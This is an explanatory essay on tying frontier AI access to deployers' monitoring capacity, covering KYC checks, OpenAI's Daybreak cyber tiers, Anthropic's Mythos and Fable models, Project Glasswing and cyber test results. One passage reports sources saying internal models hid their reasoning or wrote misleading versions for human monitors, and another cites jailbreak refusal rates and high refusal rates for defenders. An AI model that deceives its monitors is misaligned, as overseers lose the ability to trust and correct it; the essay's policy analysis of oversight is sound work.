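# Should a deployer's monitoring capacity decide who gets access to frontier AI models?

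## What monitoring capacity means and why access might depend on it

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its developer, the company that trains it, decides who may use it and on what terms. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly set conditions on access to their strongest models. A customer may have to prove its identity, state its intended use, allow its requests to be logged and deal with the alerts those logs produce. Developers set these conditions because the same abilities can be used for protection or harm. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws can help a bank repair its systems or help a thief break into them.

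Several of these conditions concern monitoring capacity, meaning the ability to record use, detect misuse, review alerts and stop the user in time. A developer usually cannot tell from an application form who will misuse a model, but if it can catch misuse once it starts, it can risk admitting more people. How far this reasoning holds depends on who monitors use and whether they would act on what they saw.

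### Early forms of gated access

The idea of tying access to monitoring is several years older than today's models. In June 2020 OpenAI offered its language model GPT-3 through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send text to the model without the customer holding a copy. OpenAI (2020) explained that if a model turned out to have harmful uses, it could cut off an API customer but could not adjust access to a model it had published. It admitted only approved customers with approved uses. Before an application went live, reviewers asked who its end users were and how the applicant planned to deal with misuse, and OpenAI said it would cut off applications with too few guardrails. A customer's ability to police its own users therefore counted towards access from the beginning, though only as one question in a review. AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully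 Released* (2021) reports that OpenAI dropped the waiting list that November and promised to widen the permitted uses as its safeguards improved.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named and explained the practice of letting people use a model without giving them a copy of it. Someone who has a copy can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, or pass it on, and the developer can never take it back. When people use the model through the cloud instead, the developer can set rules for different kinds of user, watch for violations, block offenders and withdraw a capability that proves dangerous. Shevlane compared this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. He also addressed the objection that this arrangement gives developers a great deal of power, and answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access instead.

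A year later, Egan and Heim (2023) applied the same thinking to companies that rent out computing power. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, they proposed that the US government require these companies to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, like those banks run on clients, on anyone renting enough computing power to train a frontier model. The provider would verify the customer and its owners, keep records and report high-risk cases. They preferred this to a blanket ban on Chinese customers, since a provider can shut off cloud access at any moment but nobody can recall an exported chip. They focused on the training of new models and largely set aside the use of finished ones. They also ran into the problem, which remains today, that a provider can count the hours a customer's chips run but can't easily check what the customer is doing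 with them. Today's trusted-access programs, which give vetted customers more capable or less restricted models, have much more detailed terms than these historical starting points.

### Who can see what

A bank's employees might use Claude Fable 5.2 through Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from several developers. Anthropic is the model's developer, and AWS is the cloud provider. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model in its own offices or products. The end user is the employee or a software agent acting for the employee.

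The bank can see the most because, if it logs these things, it knows who typed each request, what that person's job is, which files an agent opened and what happened next. AWS can see the text of prompts and responses. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps this text for the Fable models for up to 30 days, its staff may review it, and customers who don't agree to this can't use those models without an exemption. But AWS deals with the bank's account, so it may have little idea which of several thousand employees made a given request.

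Anthropic built the model and knows the most about its dangers, but it sees the least when customers use the model through AWS, because AWS does not pass the content on. Anthropic also tells customers that retained data stays in the cloud provider's environment. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, however, AWS required customers to opt in to a setting that let it share their data with Anthropic. For older models such as Claude Opus 4.8, AWS retains nothing. What each company can see therefore depends on contracts as much as on technology, and it can change within months.

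A request to find weaknesses in payment software is routine from a bank's security team but alarming from a cashier, and only the bank can tell who sent it. But an attacker who spreads a job over stolen accounts at ten companies will look harmless to each of them. Only a party that can see activity across customers could connect the requests.

OpenAI asks deployers, but does not require them, to attach a label to each end user's requests so that it can follow one person's activity. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends using a scrambled version of the username or email address, so that OpenAI doesn't learn who the person is.

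### Recording, detection, review and response

Monitoring capacity has four parts, each of which depends on the one before it. Recording comes first because nobody can investigate traffic that wasn't kept. It also limits which kinds of detection are possible. A per-request check looks at one interaction at a time and needs no archive, but cross-session monitoring needs one because it links activity over days or across accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and then discarding it will miss the pattern. Anthropic gives no figure for how much more misuse cross-session monitoring catches, but the reasoning is hard to fault because questions that look innocent individually may add up to a plan.

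Automated detection produces false alarms, so a person usually needs to confirm real misuse and clear the rest. Regulated companies care who that person is. A bank may hold privileged legal material or non-public information that only certain staff may read, so it will want its own people to review the flags.

The bank's choices affect how a provider responds to suspected misuse. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, when suspicious activity on its cyber-capable models passes a threshold, OpenAI may suspend the user concerned, after human review and warnings, if the deployer has labelled its end users. Otherwise, it may suspend the whole organisation. A banned user may open another account, and OpenAI's *Safety checks* leaves it to the deployer to prevent that. AWS acts at the level of the organisation. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may email the account holder for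 information about a suspected violation and may suspend a customer that does not reply.

A software agent can do damage in minutes, and email is a slow way to stop it. For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI advises deployers to check each proposed action before it runs, hold risky ones for human approval, and block all actions when no review is available. Only the deployer can do this, because it controls the systems the agent acts on.

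A weakness in any one part limits the whole. Suppose, for illustration, that each part works 90% of the time when the part before it has worked. The four parts together then stop about 66% of misuse (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If review works only half the time because the bank has too few analysts, the figure drops to about 36%, and more complete logs can't make up the difference.

### Two meanings of the phrase

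"Monitoring capacity" can mean developer visibility, which is how much of a customer's use the developer, or a cloud provider acting for it, can see. It can also mean self-monitoring, which is how well the customer watches its own staff, users and agents. A large bank with a zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement, under which the developer keeps no prompts or responses after processing them, may be excellent at self-monitoring but almost invisible to the developer. If a three-person start-up runs a public chatbot on ordinary API terms, the developer can read its logs, but the start-up has no security team and may not know who its users are. Which of these customers is shut out therefore depends on which kind of monitoring an access rule requires.

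Self-monitoring helps when the customer is honest and the threat comes from a rogue employee, a stolen password or a misbehaving agent. It does not protect against a dishonest customer, so the developer also needs to see how the customer uses the model, or have some other reason to trust the organisation.

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced in September 2026, leaves detection with the developer but moves recording and review to the customer. Anthropic designed it after consulting, among others, a body whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. A bank can keep the logs in its own cloud storage under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search the logs for signs of serious misuse and send any flags to the bank without review by Anthropic staff. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay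 in your cloud* concludes that a regulated company now has to staff the alert queue. Much depends on the bank's own diligence, because Anthropic's announcement includes no deadline for dealing with a flag and no penalty for ignoring one.

### Denial, conditions or general release

A developer with a dangerous new capability has three broad options. Blanket denial keeps it from every outside customer. Conditional access grants it to customers who meet stated requirements, and is the only option under which a deployer's monitoring can decide who gets access. General release offers the model to everyone and relies on safeguards built into the model and the service. Policy writers divide these options slightly differently. *Asymmetry by Design*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls its strictest approach "deny by default", but selected defenders still get access, so here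 it counts as a severe form of conditional access.

The case for blanket denial is strongest when the danger comes more from the model than from the customer. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources. Many of their colleagues no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be released safely. The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. If that is right, a bank gets limited assurance from reviewing its logs diligently, since the logs may also be misleading. The sources are anonymous and the article gives little detail of the tests, so outsiders can't judge how general the problem is.

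A second argument for denying access is the risk of leaks. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that an unauthorised group had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. The group reportedly got in partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. This case supports denial less than it seems to, because a developer can have contractors even if its model has no customers. Anthropic made a related point when it told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

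The best argument for conditional access is that it gives defenders time to fix software flaws. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, note that AI can already find these flaws faster than people can fix them, because a patch needs careful testing before anyone installs it. If trusted defenders get the model first, they can repair the worst flaws before attackers have the same ability. Monitoring strengthens this case, because a developer that can detect abuse and revoke access can admit customers it could not otherwise vouch for. However, the head start is short. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate from past trends that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run unsupervised, lag about eight months behind. They also admit that managed access delays benefits, makes developers' claims harder to check and divides organisations into those with access and those without. The hospitals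 and water utilities they most want to protect have long underinvested in security and would probably do badly on a test of how well they monitor themselves.

Those who favour general release also use the example of a bank. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that if the bank and an attacker have the same model, the bank has the advantage because it can scan its own source code and fix a vulnerability permanently. On this view, restricting access mostly hurts defenders who are too small to be chosen, while attackers use whatever else is available. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that gated releases may also concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe recalls that earlier hacking tools such as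 Metasploit raised the same fears and ended up helping defenders, though he accepts that evidence might one day justify restricting a model.

The think tank's claim that attackers already have equivalent tools is weaker. It relies on a test in which small open-weight models detected flaws that Mythos had found, but the testers gave them the relevant code, so the models didn't have to search for it. The comparison is also many months old now. Supporters of openness also concede that monitoring has some value. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* grants that closed models let a developer watch for malicious use and suspend offenders, but insists that many parties share responsibility for managing risk.

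### Capacity without willingness

The main doubt about using monitoring capacity as a test is that an organisation may be able to monitor and choose not to. The clearest example is TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, which pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to breaking the law that requires banks to watch for laundering. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) reports that from 2018 to April 2024 the bank left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, without automated monitoring. The bank also told branches to stop filing internal reports on certain suspicious customers, and more than $5 billion moved through accounts it had already decided to close.

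The bank had the means to prevent these failures. Senior executives held its budget flat while profits and risks grew, and they postponed or cancelled monitoring projects. Elements of the program still "appeared adequate on paper", which is roughly what a developer would see if it judged applicants by their written policies and software. The comparison is imperfect because a bank earns money from the transactions it fails to stop, while a company that monitors its own staff mostly does not. It fits better where the deployer sells a product built on the model, because every user it blocks is a lost customer. The developer is similarly tempted not to cut off a large deployer.

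Willingness to comply does respond to consequences. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for more than a decade after 1972, and few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Reporting then rose sharply, as did customers' efforts to evade it.

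## Setting permission tiers

A developer has to decide which model abilities require close monitoring before it can judge whether a bank monitors its staff well enough. A permission tier is a level of access with its own allowed uses, safeguards and entry requirements. Developers have worked out their tiers in most detail for cybersecurity, where they sort tasks by potential damage and then decide who may request each one.

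### Which abilities to restrict

OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that requires stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. In September it rated a new model, Astra, as Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world systems and write working exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in) for them, all without human help. A model also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

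Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing. OpenAI worried that the model's training data had included the answers, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested it on a hardened browser and operating system. It escaped the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, and gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account.

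The Critical rating did not prevent Astra's release. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It then planned a general release in which only a small group of testers would at first get the advanced cyber abilities. This kind of threshold determines how strong the safeguards must be, but not who may use the model with fewer of them.

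That second decision is hard because of the dual-use problem. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) notes that a person who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code may be planning to patch them or to break in. OpenAI therefore sorts requests by task. Anyone may ask for help reviewing code and writing patches. Analysing malware requires more trust, and writing exploits and penetration testing require more still. In a penetration test, a team attacks a network with its owner's permission to find the weak points. The steps can be identical to those of a real attack, and the only difference may be a contract that the model cannot check.

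### The Zero Energy test

The best recent evidence about what these models can do without safeguards comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. On December 1, 2026, it published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network had been through a security design review and had no intentionally planted way in. The institute's earlier test network was small and weakly defended, yet no model had beaten it until Claude Mythos Preview did in April.

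GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

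The task was easier for the models because the AI Security Institute switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them a head start. Thesis9 concludes that the result does not show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) includes the same warning about public deployment.

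A test without safeguards is more useful for designing tiers, though, because a trusted customer gets a model with some safeguards removed, and so does a thief who steals that customer's account. The top tiers keep some protections, so the test overstates what such a customer could do, but it still gives a developer good reason to limit who can use the less restricted versions. If an attack can take little more than five hours, a deployer that reviews its alerts the next working day will often be too late to stop it.

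*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI evaluation company Irregular, reports less dramatic results from tests on real software and hardware. Success rates rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenge, so the best-protected systems may still be out of reach, at least for this version. But an attacker needs only one way in and can try many times, so a 39% success rate is less reassuring than it may seem. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by calling on organisations to reassess their resilience.

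### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's main tiers are Claude Fable 5, released to the general public in June 2026, and Claude Mythos 5, released that month to a small group of approved organisations. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* explains that both are the same underlying model. When a Fable 5 user asks about certain subjects, including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the system passes the question to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has the cyber safeguards lifted.

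Anthropic kept this arrangement for the current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams apply through a Cyber Verification Program, which also covers advanced cyber abilities on the Opus and Sonnet models. Biologists apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program.

For users outside the restricted fields, the safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards activated. Its published comparison gives cybersecurity scores only for Mythos 5.2, so readers can't tell how much performance security teams lose by staying on Fable, though the loss should be largest in their field.

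A security team applying to the cyber program can partly justify its access by showing that it owns the network it wants to attack or has the owner's permission. A biologist applying to the biology program has no equivalent proof, because a dangerous pathogen could harm people with no connection to the laboratory. The developer therefore probably has to rely more on the institution's reputation and the purpose of the research. Anthropic has published much less about how it admits biologists than OpenAI has about how it admits security teams.

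### OpenAI's ladder

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026 and has added tiers to it since. The program now belongs to a wider security effort called Daybreak, with a Blue tier for most defenders and a Red tier for work that closely resembles an attack. These are the levels in the terms OpenAI had in force in November 2026:

| Level | What the customer gets | Typical work | Who can have it |
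|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | General models with the usual safeguards | Code review, patching, threat modelling | Any customer |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on some general models, though not on Astra | Sorting vulnerabilities, malware analysis, incident response | Approved individuals and organisations |
| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals on general models including Astra, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber | Penetration testing, exploit development | Approved businesses |
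| Red with extra approval | GPT-6 Cyber as well | The same work with a stronger model | Businesses that OpenAI approves for this model |

OpenAI added the last row in November. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers because the model could make cyberattacks much worse in the wrong hands.

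Moving from Blue to Red access expands what a model will do far more than moving from Standard to Blue, at least for the most sensitive work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models carried out advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which needs Red access, completed 95.0%. OpenAI chose requests from the dangerous end of the range, so the test doesn't measure what Blue adds for everyday defensive work. For requests like these, the important decision is whom to approve for Red, because an attacker approved by mistake would get help with nearly all of them, whereas Blue access would add little.

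At first, the specialised models differed from the general ones mostly in which requests they would carry out. OpenAI said in May that it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and didn't expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test. It trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at some specialised tasks too, but that model did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter reports. Customers in the upper tiers are therefore getting a more permissive model at least as much as a more capable one, so the developer's decision to grant access depends heavily on what it knows about the customer.

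OpenAI also gives less than standard access to accounts it judges to be higher risk. Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from these accounts, and OpenAI has widened the context its monitoring systems use to catch abuse by their users. In these cases, OpenAI's own monitoring helps set the tier, regardless of how well the customer can monitor itself.

The two companies' designs share a weakness, because both rely on safeguards to block dangerous abilities that the model already has. Anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards has Mythos's abilities, because the underlying model is the same. OpenAI keeps its specialised models separate, but it also offers ordinary customers Astra, the model that reached the Critical threshold. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared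 with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not refuse the remaining requests, roughly one in twelve, so OpenAI has to rely on its other filters and on monitoring to catch them.

### The same flaw at three levels of access

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) includes two example requests, both about a known flaw in popular web software, with the responses that customers at different access levels would get. At the time, the program had three levels: ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with trusted access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber.

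A user first asks for a working demonstration of the flaw, with instructions. Security teams often want this to check that a patch works. For an ordinary user, either the system flags the request and suggests applying for trusted access, or the model declines to write the exploit and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks whether a system runs an affected version. For a customer with trusted access, the same model writes the demonstration and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

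The user then asks the model to run the exploit against a live website. This time GPT-5.5 with trusted access declines. It offers to help find out whether the customer's own systems are exposed and to plan a check that doesn't involve breaking in. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack tool and confirms that it works on a local test server.

The request to attack a live website doesn't show that the user has the owner's permission. The more permissive model goes ahead because of the account the request comes from. OpenAI has in effect moved the question of permission from the request to the account's approval, perhaps months earlier, when a business described the work it planned to do. If one of the business's testers later enters the wrong address, or a competitor's, the model may not detect this. The business is best placed to catch it because it knows which systems it has permission to test,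 so its self-monitoring matters more as the tier rises.

In an example OpenAI gave in August, GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to write a tool that bypasses the protection on a computer's stored passwords, while models at lower tiers refused. OpenAI forbids credential theft at every tier, but the top-tier model may provide tools that a thief could use, so OpenAI has to enforce the rule by means other than refusal.

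### What an approved customer agrees to

Some of those means are contractual. Businesses that join Trusted Access for Cyber sign an addendum to their normal contract with OpenAI. It limits them to legitimate, defensive and authorised security work by their own personnel. It also bans "Cyber Abuse", including unauthorised access, data theft, destructive software and help for sanctioned groups, but allows research and authorised testing.

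OpenAI approves specific credentials, namely the organisation's account, its API keys and the IDs of individual end users. The customer may give access only to staff who need it, and is responsible for everything done with those credentials, even if they are stolen. It must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects unauthorised access or any use outside the approved purpose. It must also report material changes to the information in its application. For example, a company that applied as a defender of its own network and then began attacking other companies' networks for hire would have to report the change, and OpenAI could treat a failure to do so as a material breach.

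Access also depends on account security, because someone who stole an account would bypass the vetting. Individuals who join Daybreak need a physical security key and at least one other secure way to sign in, and they can no longer log in with a password. Existing individual members had until October 1, 2026 to comply. Under the May rules, organisations could instead confirm that their own sign-in system resisted phishing. An organisation with GPT-6 Cyber must also list the network addresses its API requests may come from. The remaining entry requirements are identity checks.

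OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund whenever it thinks this is necessary for safety or its business. It can also demand more documents or add new conditions. If a customer breaks the addendum and a third party suffers harm, the customer must pay the costs that OpenAI owes to that third party, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. Government bodies that cannot legally accept such an indemnity clause are exempt.

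The addendum doesn't require logs, staff to review alerts or a set response time. OpenAI asks applicants about their cybersecurity capabilities, and it also weighs their identity, the risks, the intended use and how much they could strengthen security more widely. Self-monitoring may come up under cybersecurity capabilities, but OpenAI doesn't name it as a requirement.

This gives the customer mixed incentives. The customer has to report only what it knows or reasonably suspects, so a company that rarely looks at its logs will have less to report. But unlimited liability encourages monitoring, because a large bank, for example, has a lot to lose from a lawsuit and will want to catch a rogue tester early. A small firm with few assets has less to lose, since it could not pay a large claim, and it is also less likely to have a security team. The contract therefore encourages monitoring most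 among companies that probably do it already.

### Approval stops at the customer's own staff

Approval for Daybreak covers internal use only. A customer may not resell the access, build it into a product or let outside users reach it. OpenAI applies this rule however well the customer can monitor those users. A software company could log every request, check each client's identity and have analysts on duty all night, and it still couldn't offer its Daybreak access to those clients. A less careful company may use the same models on its own systems once OpenAI has approved it.

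The rule makes sense if OpenAI wants to know who is behind each request. When a deployer passes access on, OpenAI has checked the deployer but not the deployer's clients, who may have clients of their own. The deployer would also be judging its own paying customers, the same conflict of interest that contributed to TD Bank's monitoring failure. But the rule treats a deployer with excellent controls the same as one with none.

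OpenAI has made the rule easier to comply with. In a June 2026 version of its help page *Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI told companies to reserve a whole organisation or workspace for internal security work. By November, a company that also served the public could enable Daybreak for selected internal projects and leave it off elsewhere.

OpenAI also makes an exception for chosen security firms. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched a partner program in June that lets vendors use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in their products and services for customers. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* names Cloudflare and Cisco among the companies that could take part. A small business could benefit from the model through such a vendor without passing OpenAI's checks or watching for misuse itself.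 But OpenAI gives some security companies an advantage over their rivals this way. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has joined talent, data and infrastructure as a source of competitive advantage in the industry.

Anthropic has widened access in a similar way. According to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, security companies have been building Mythos 5 into their products, and businesses on Anthropic's Enterprise plans can use the model inside Claude Security, a tool that scans code and suggests patches. A business that can only submit code and receive a list of flaws has fewer ways to misuse the model than one that can give it any instruction. An attacker could still submit code from software that other people use, but a developer that narrows the task this way has less need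 to rely on the customer's monitoring.

### When OpenAI cannot see the user

In April 2026, OpenAI explicitly tied access to how much it could see about the customer. It was expanding its trusted access program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and introducing GPT-5.4-Cyber for those in the highest tiers. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warned that access to such models might come with limits on "no-visibility uses", such as zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI was especially concerned about customers who reached its models through another company's platform, where it might know less about the user, the setting and the purpose of a request.

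The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* took this to mean that customers in the highest tier might have to give up ZDR. OpenAI did not ban ZDR outright or say which customers would have to accept limits. It was about to remove some of the model's refusals and wanted to compensate by seeing more of what customers did. A bank with strict confidentiality rules and an excellent security team could therefore have a harder time getting access than a less capable company that let OpenAI keep its data.

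Both limits were less strict by November. Joining Daybreak still does not give a customer ZDR, but a customer with a ZDR project can use GPT-6 Cyber if it sets up the Private Safety Processing feature. Customers can also reach some Daybreak models through Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic lets eligible members of its Cyber Verification Program who already have ZDR keep it for Mythos 5.2 until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards becomes available. These changes suggest that developer visibility was partly an engineering problem, and that both companies would rather work around it than lose customers with good reasons for secrecy.

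### Project Glasswing and the cost of denial

Project Glasswing was the narrowest of these schemes when it began. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations so they could look for flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

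The partners soon found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. It chose them mainly by how much damage an attack on their software could do. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model.

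Under blanket denial, none of these organisations would have had Mythos Preview. The 10,000 flaws, about 200 for each of the first partners, are a rough estimate of what they would have missed. The estimate is probably too high, because they could have found some of the flaws with weaker tools. By mid-April, OpenAI's Codex Security, a scanning tool that did not depend on such a restricted model, had helped fix more than 3,000 high and critical flaws. The two companies examined different software over different periods, so the difference between their figures does not measure the loss. But defenders without the strongest model still had useful alternatives.

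Anthropic also acknowledges that patching lags behind discovery, and its June announcement doesn't give the total number of flaws that partners had fixed. A list of the unfixed flaws would be very valuable to a thief. Wider access would most benefit organisations that can repair their own software quickly. It would be less useful to volunteers who maintain open-source projects and already receive more reports than they can handle.

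The benefit of denying access also depends on how soon other companies catch up. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. If that forecast is right, a developer that refuses everyone delays the danger by months at most, and defenders spend those months without the tool. If rivals instead needed several years, denying access would improve safety much more. The release of GPT-6 Astra later the same year suggests that the forecast was about right, though OpenAI released it with safeguards.

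Defenders are also held back when a developer grants them access but its model keeps refusing their requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them faced high refusal rates across the leading models. One early customer, the security company SpecterOps, told OpenAI that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to complete tasks that older models had failed at, on and off, for weeks. OpenAI chose which customers to quote, so this is weak evidence about the typical user, but it is consistent with the jump from 2.0% to 95.0% in OpenAI's own test.

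Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing, with about 200 partners, had reached fewer than one in 500 of them. Anthropic said at the time that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for the general release of a model with such cyber abilities. A week later it released Fable 5, which avoided this problem by sending cyber questions to a weaker model. Most people could then use the new model for other work, but defenders outside the approved group still lacked its full cyber abilities.

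In April OpenAI objected to choosing defenders by hand, saying it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised to rely on objective criteria such as identity checks. That approach can admit many more people than a list of partners, but the developer must monitor use better, because proof of identity reveals little about what a person will do with the model. OpenAI's practice has moved somewhat closer to Anthropic's, since it now approves GPT-6 Cyber customers separately and limits Red access to businesses.

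Glasswing's partners were chosen mostly because a successful attack on them would be so serious. A rule that put monitoring capacity first might have excluded some of the water and healthcare organisations that joined in June. Developers can reduce this conflict by helping such organisations meet the conditions for access. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to providers of essential services through its Daybreak for Frontline Defenders. The money covers training and technical support as well as cheaper access, and a utility without a security team may need the training more than the discount.

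## Checking who the customer is

OpenAI has promised to admit defenders by objective criteria, which it can do only if it knows who they are. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks establish this. They also make monitoring more useful, because a developer that doesn't know who opened a banned account can't easily stop that person from opening another.

### The steps of a check

If a bank wants a restricted cyber model for its security team, a thorough check starts with the employee who applies. The employee photographs a passport and takes a live picture of their face, and software compares the two, so a stolen passport alone is not enough. The developer then looks the bank up in an official register, finds out who owns it, and checks the names of the bank, its owners and the applicant against sanctions lists. It also asks what the bank will use the model for and whether the employee has authority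 to sign for the bank. After approval, the bank reports changes such as a new owner, and the developer repeats the relevant steps.

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish requirements that cover part of this:

| Step | OpenAI: API organisations | OpenAI: businesses in the cyber program | Anthropic: identity verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document | Physical government ID | Government ID | Physical government ID |
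| Live photo | If requested | Not stated | If requested |
| Business registration | Legal name and address; registration or tax number if requested | Basic business details | Legal name, address and registration number |
| Ownership | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Sanctions screening | Possible "compliance or risk screening" | Terms forbid helping sanctioned groups | Not stated |
| Stated use | Activities or intended use | Yes | Not stated |
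| Authority to sign | Proof if requested | Applicant declares it | Not stated |
| Later changes | Not stated | Customer must report them | Not stated |

OpenAI has expanded its check since introducing it. In April 2025, it asked for a government-issued ID, and each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a 'first step,' say analysts*. There is now also a business check, and each person can verify only one account or organisation, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*. Some products require one of these checks and others require both, so the table shows the most a customer may have to complete.

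For OpenAI's cyber program, individuals could verify their identity online in April 2026 through Persona, an identity-checking company, but OpenAI required a separate application for its strongest tools. A person who applies on behalf of a business must declare that the form is accurate after reasonable inquiry, and that the business has given every internal approval it needs to comply. Anthropic also started using Persona in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* reports that the process matches a selfie to the ID and tests whether a live person took it. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company is introducing the checks for "a few use cases".

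Ownership is the most serious gap in the table. A company can be properly registered and still belong to someone the developer would refuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that the Chinese AI company MiniMax used a shell company, with no obvious links to it, to sell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A registration check would confirm that such a company exists, but only an ownership check could find its parent. Anthropic refuses commercial access to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, a policy it can't reliably enforce without knowing who owns its customers.

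### What a check can and cannot establish

A successful check lets the developer trace an account to a person or firm. The developer can then ban that customer as well as the account, and the police have someone to look for. OpenAI could hardly enforce the unlimited liability in its cyber terms if it didn't know whom to sue.

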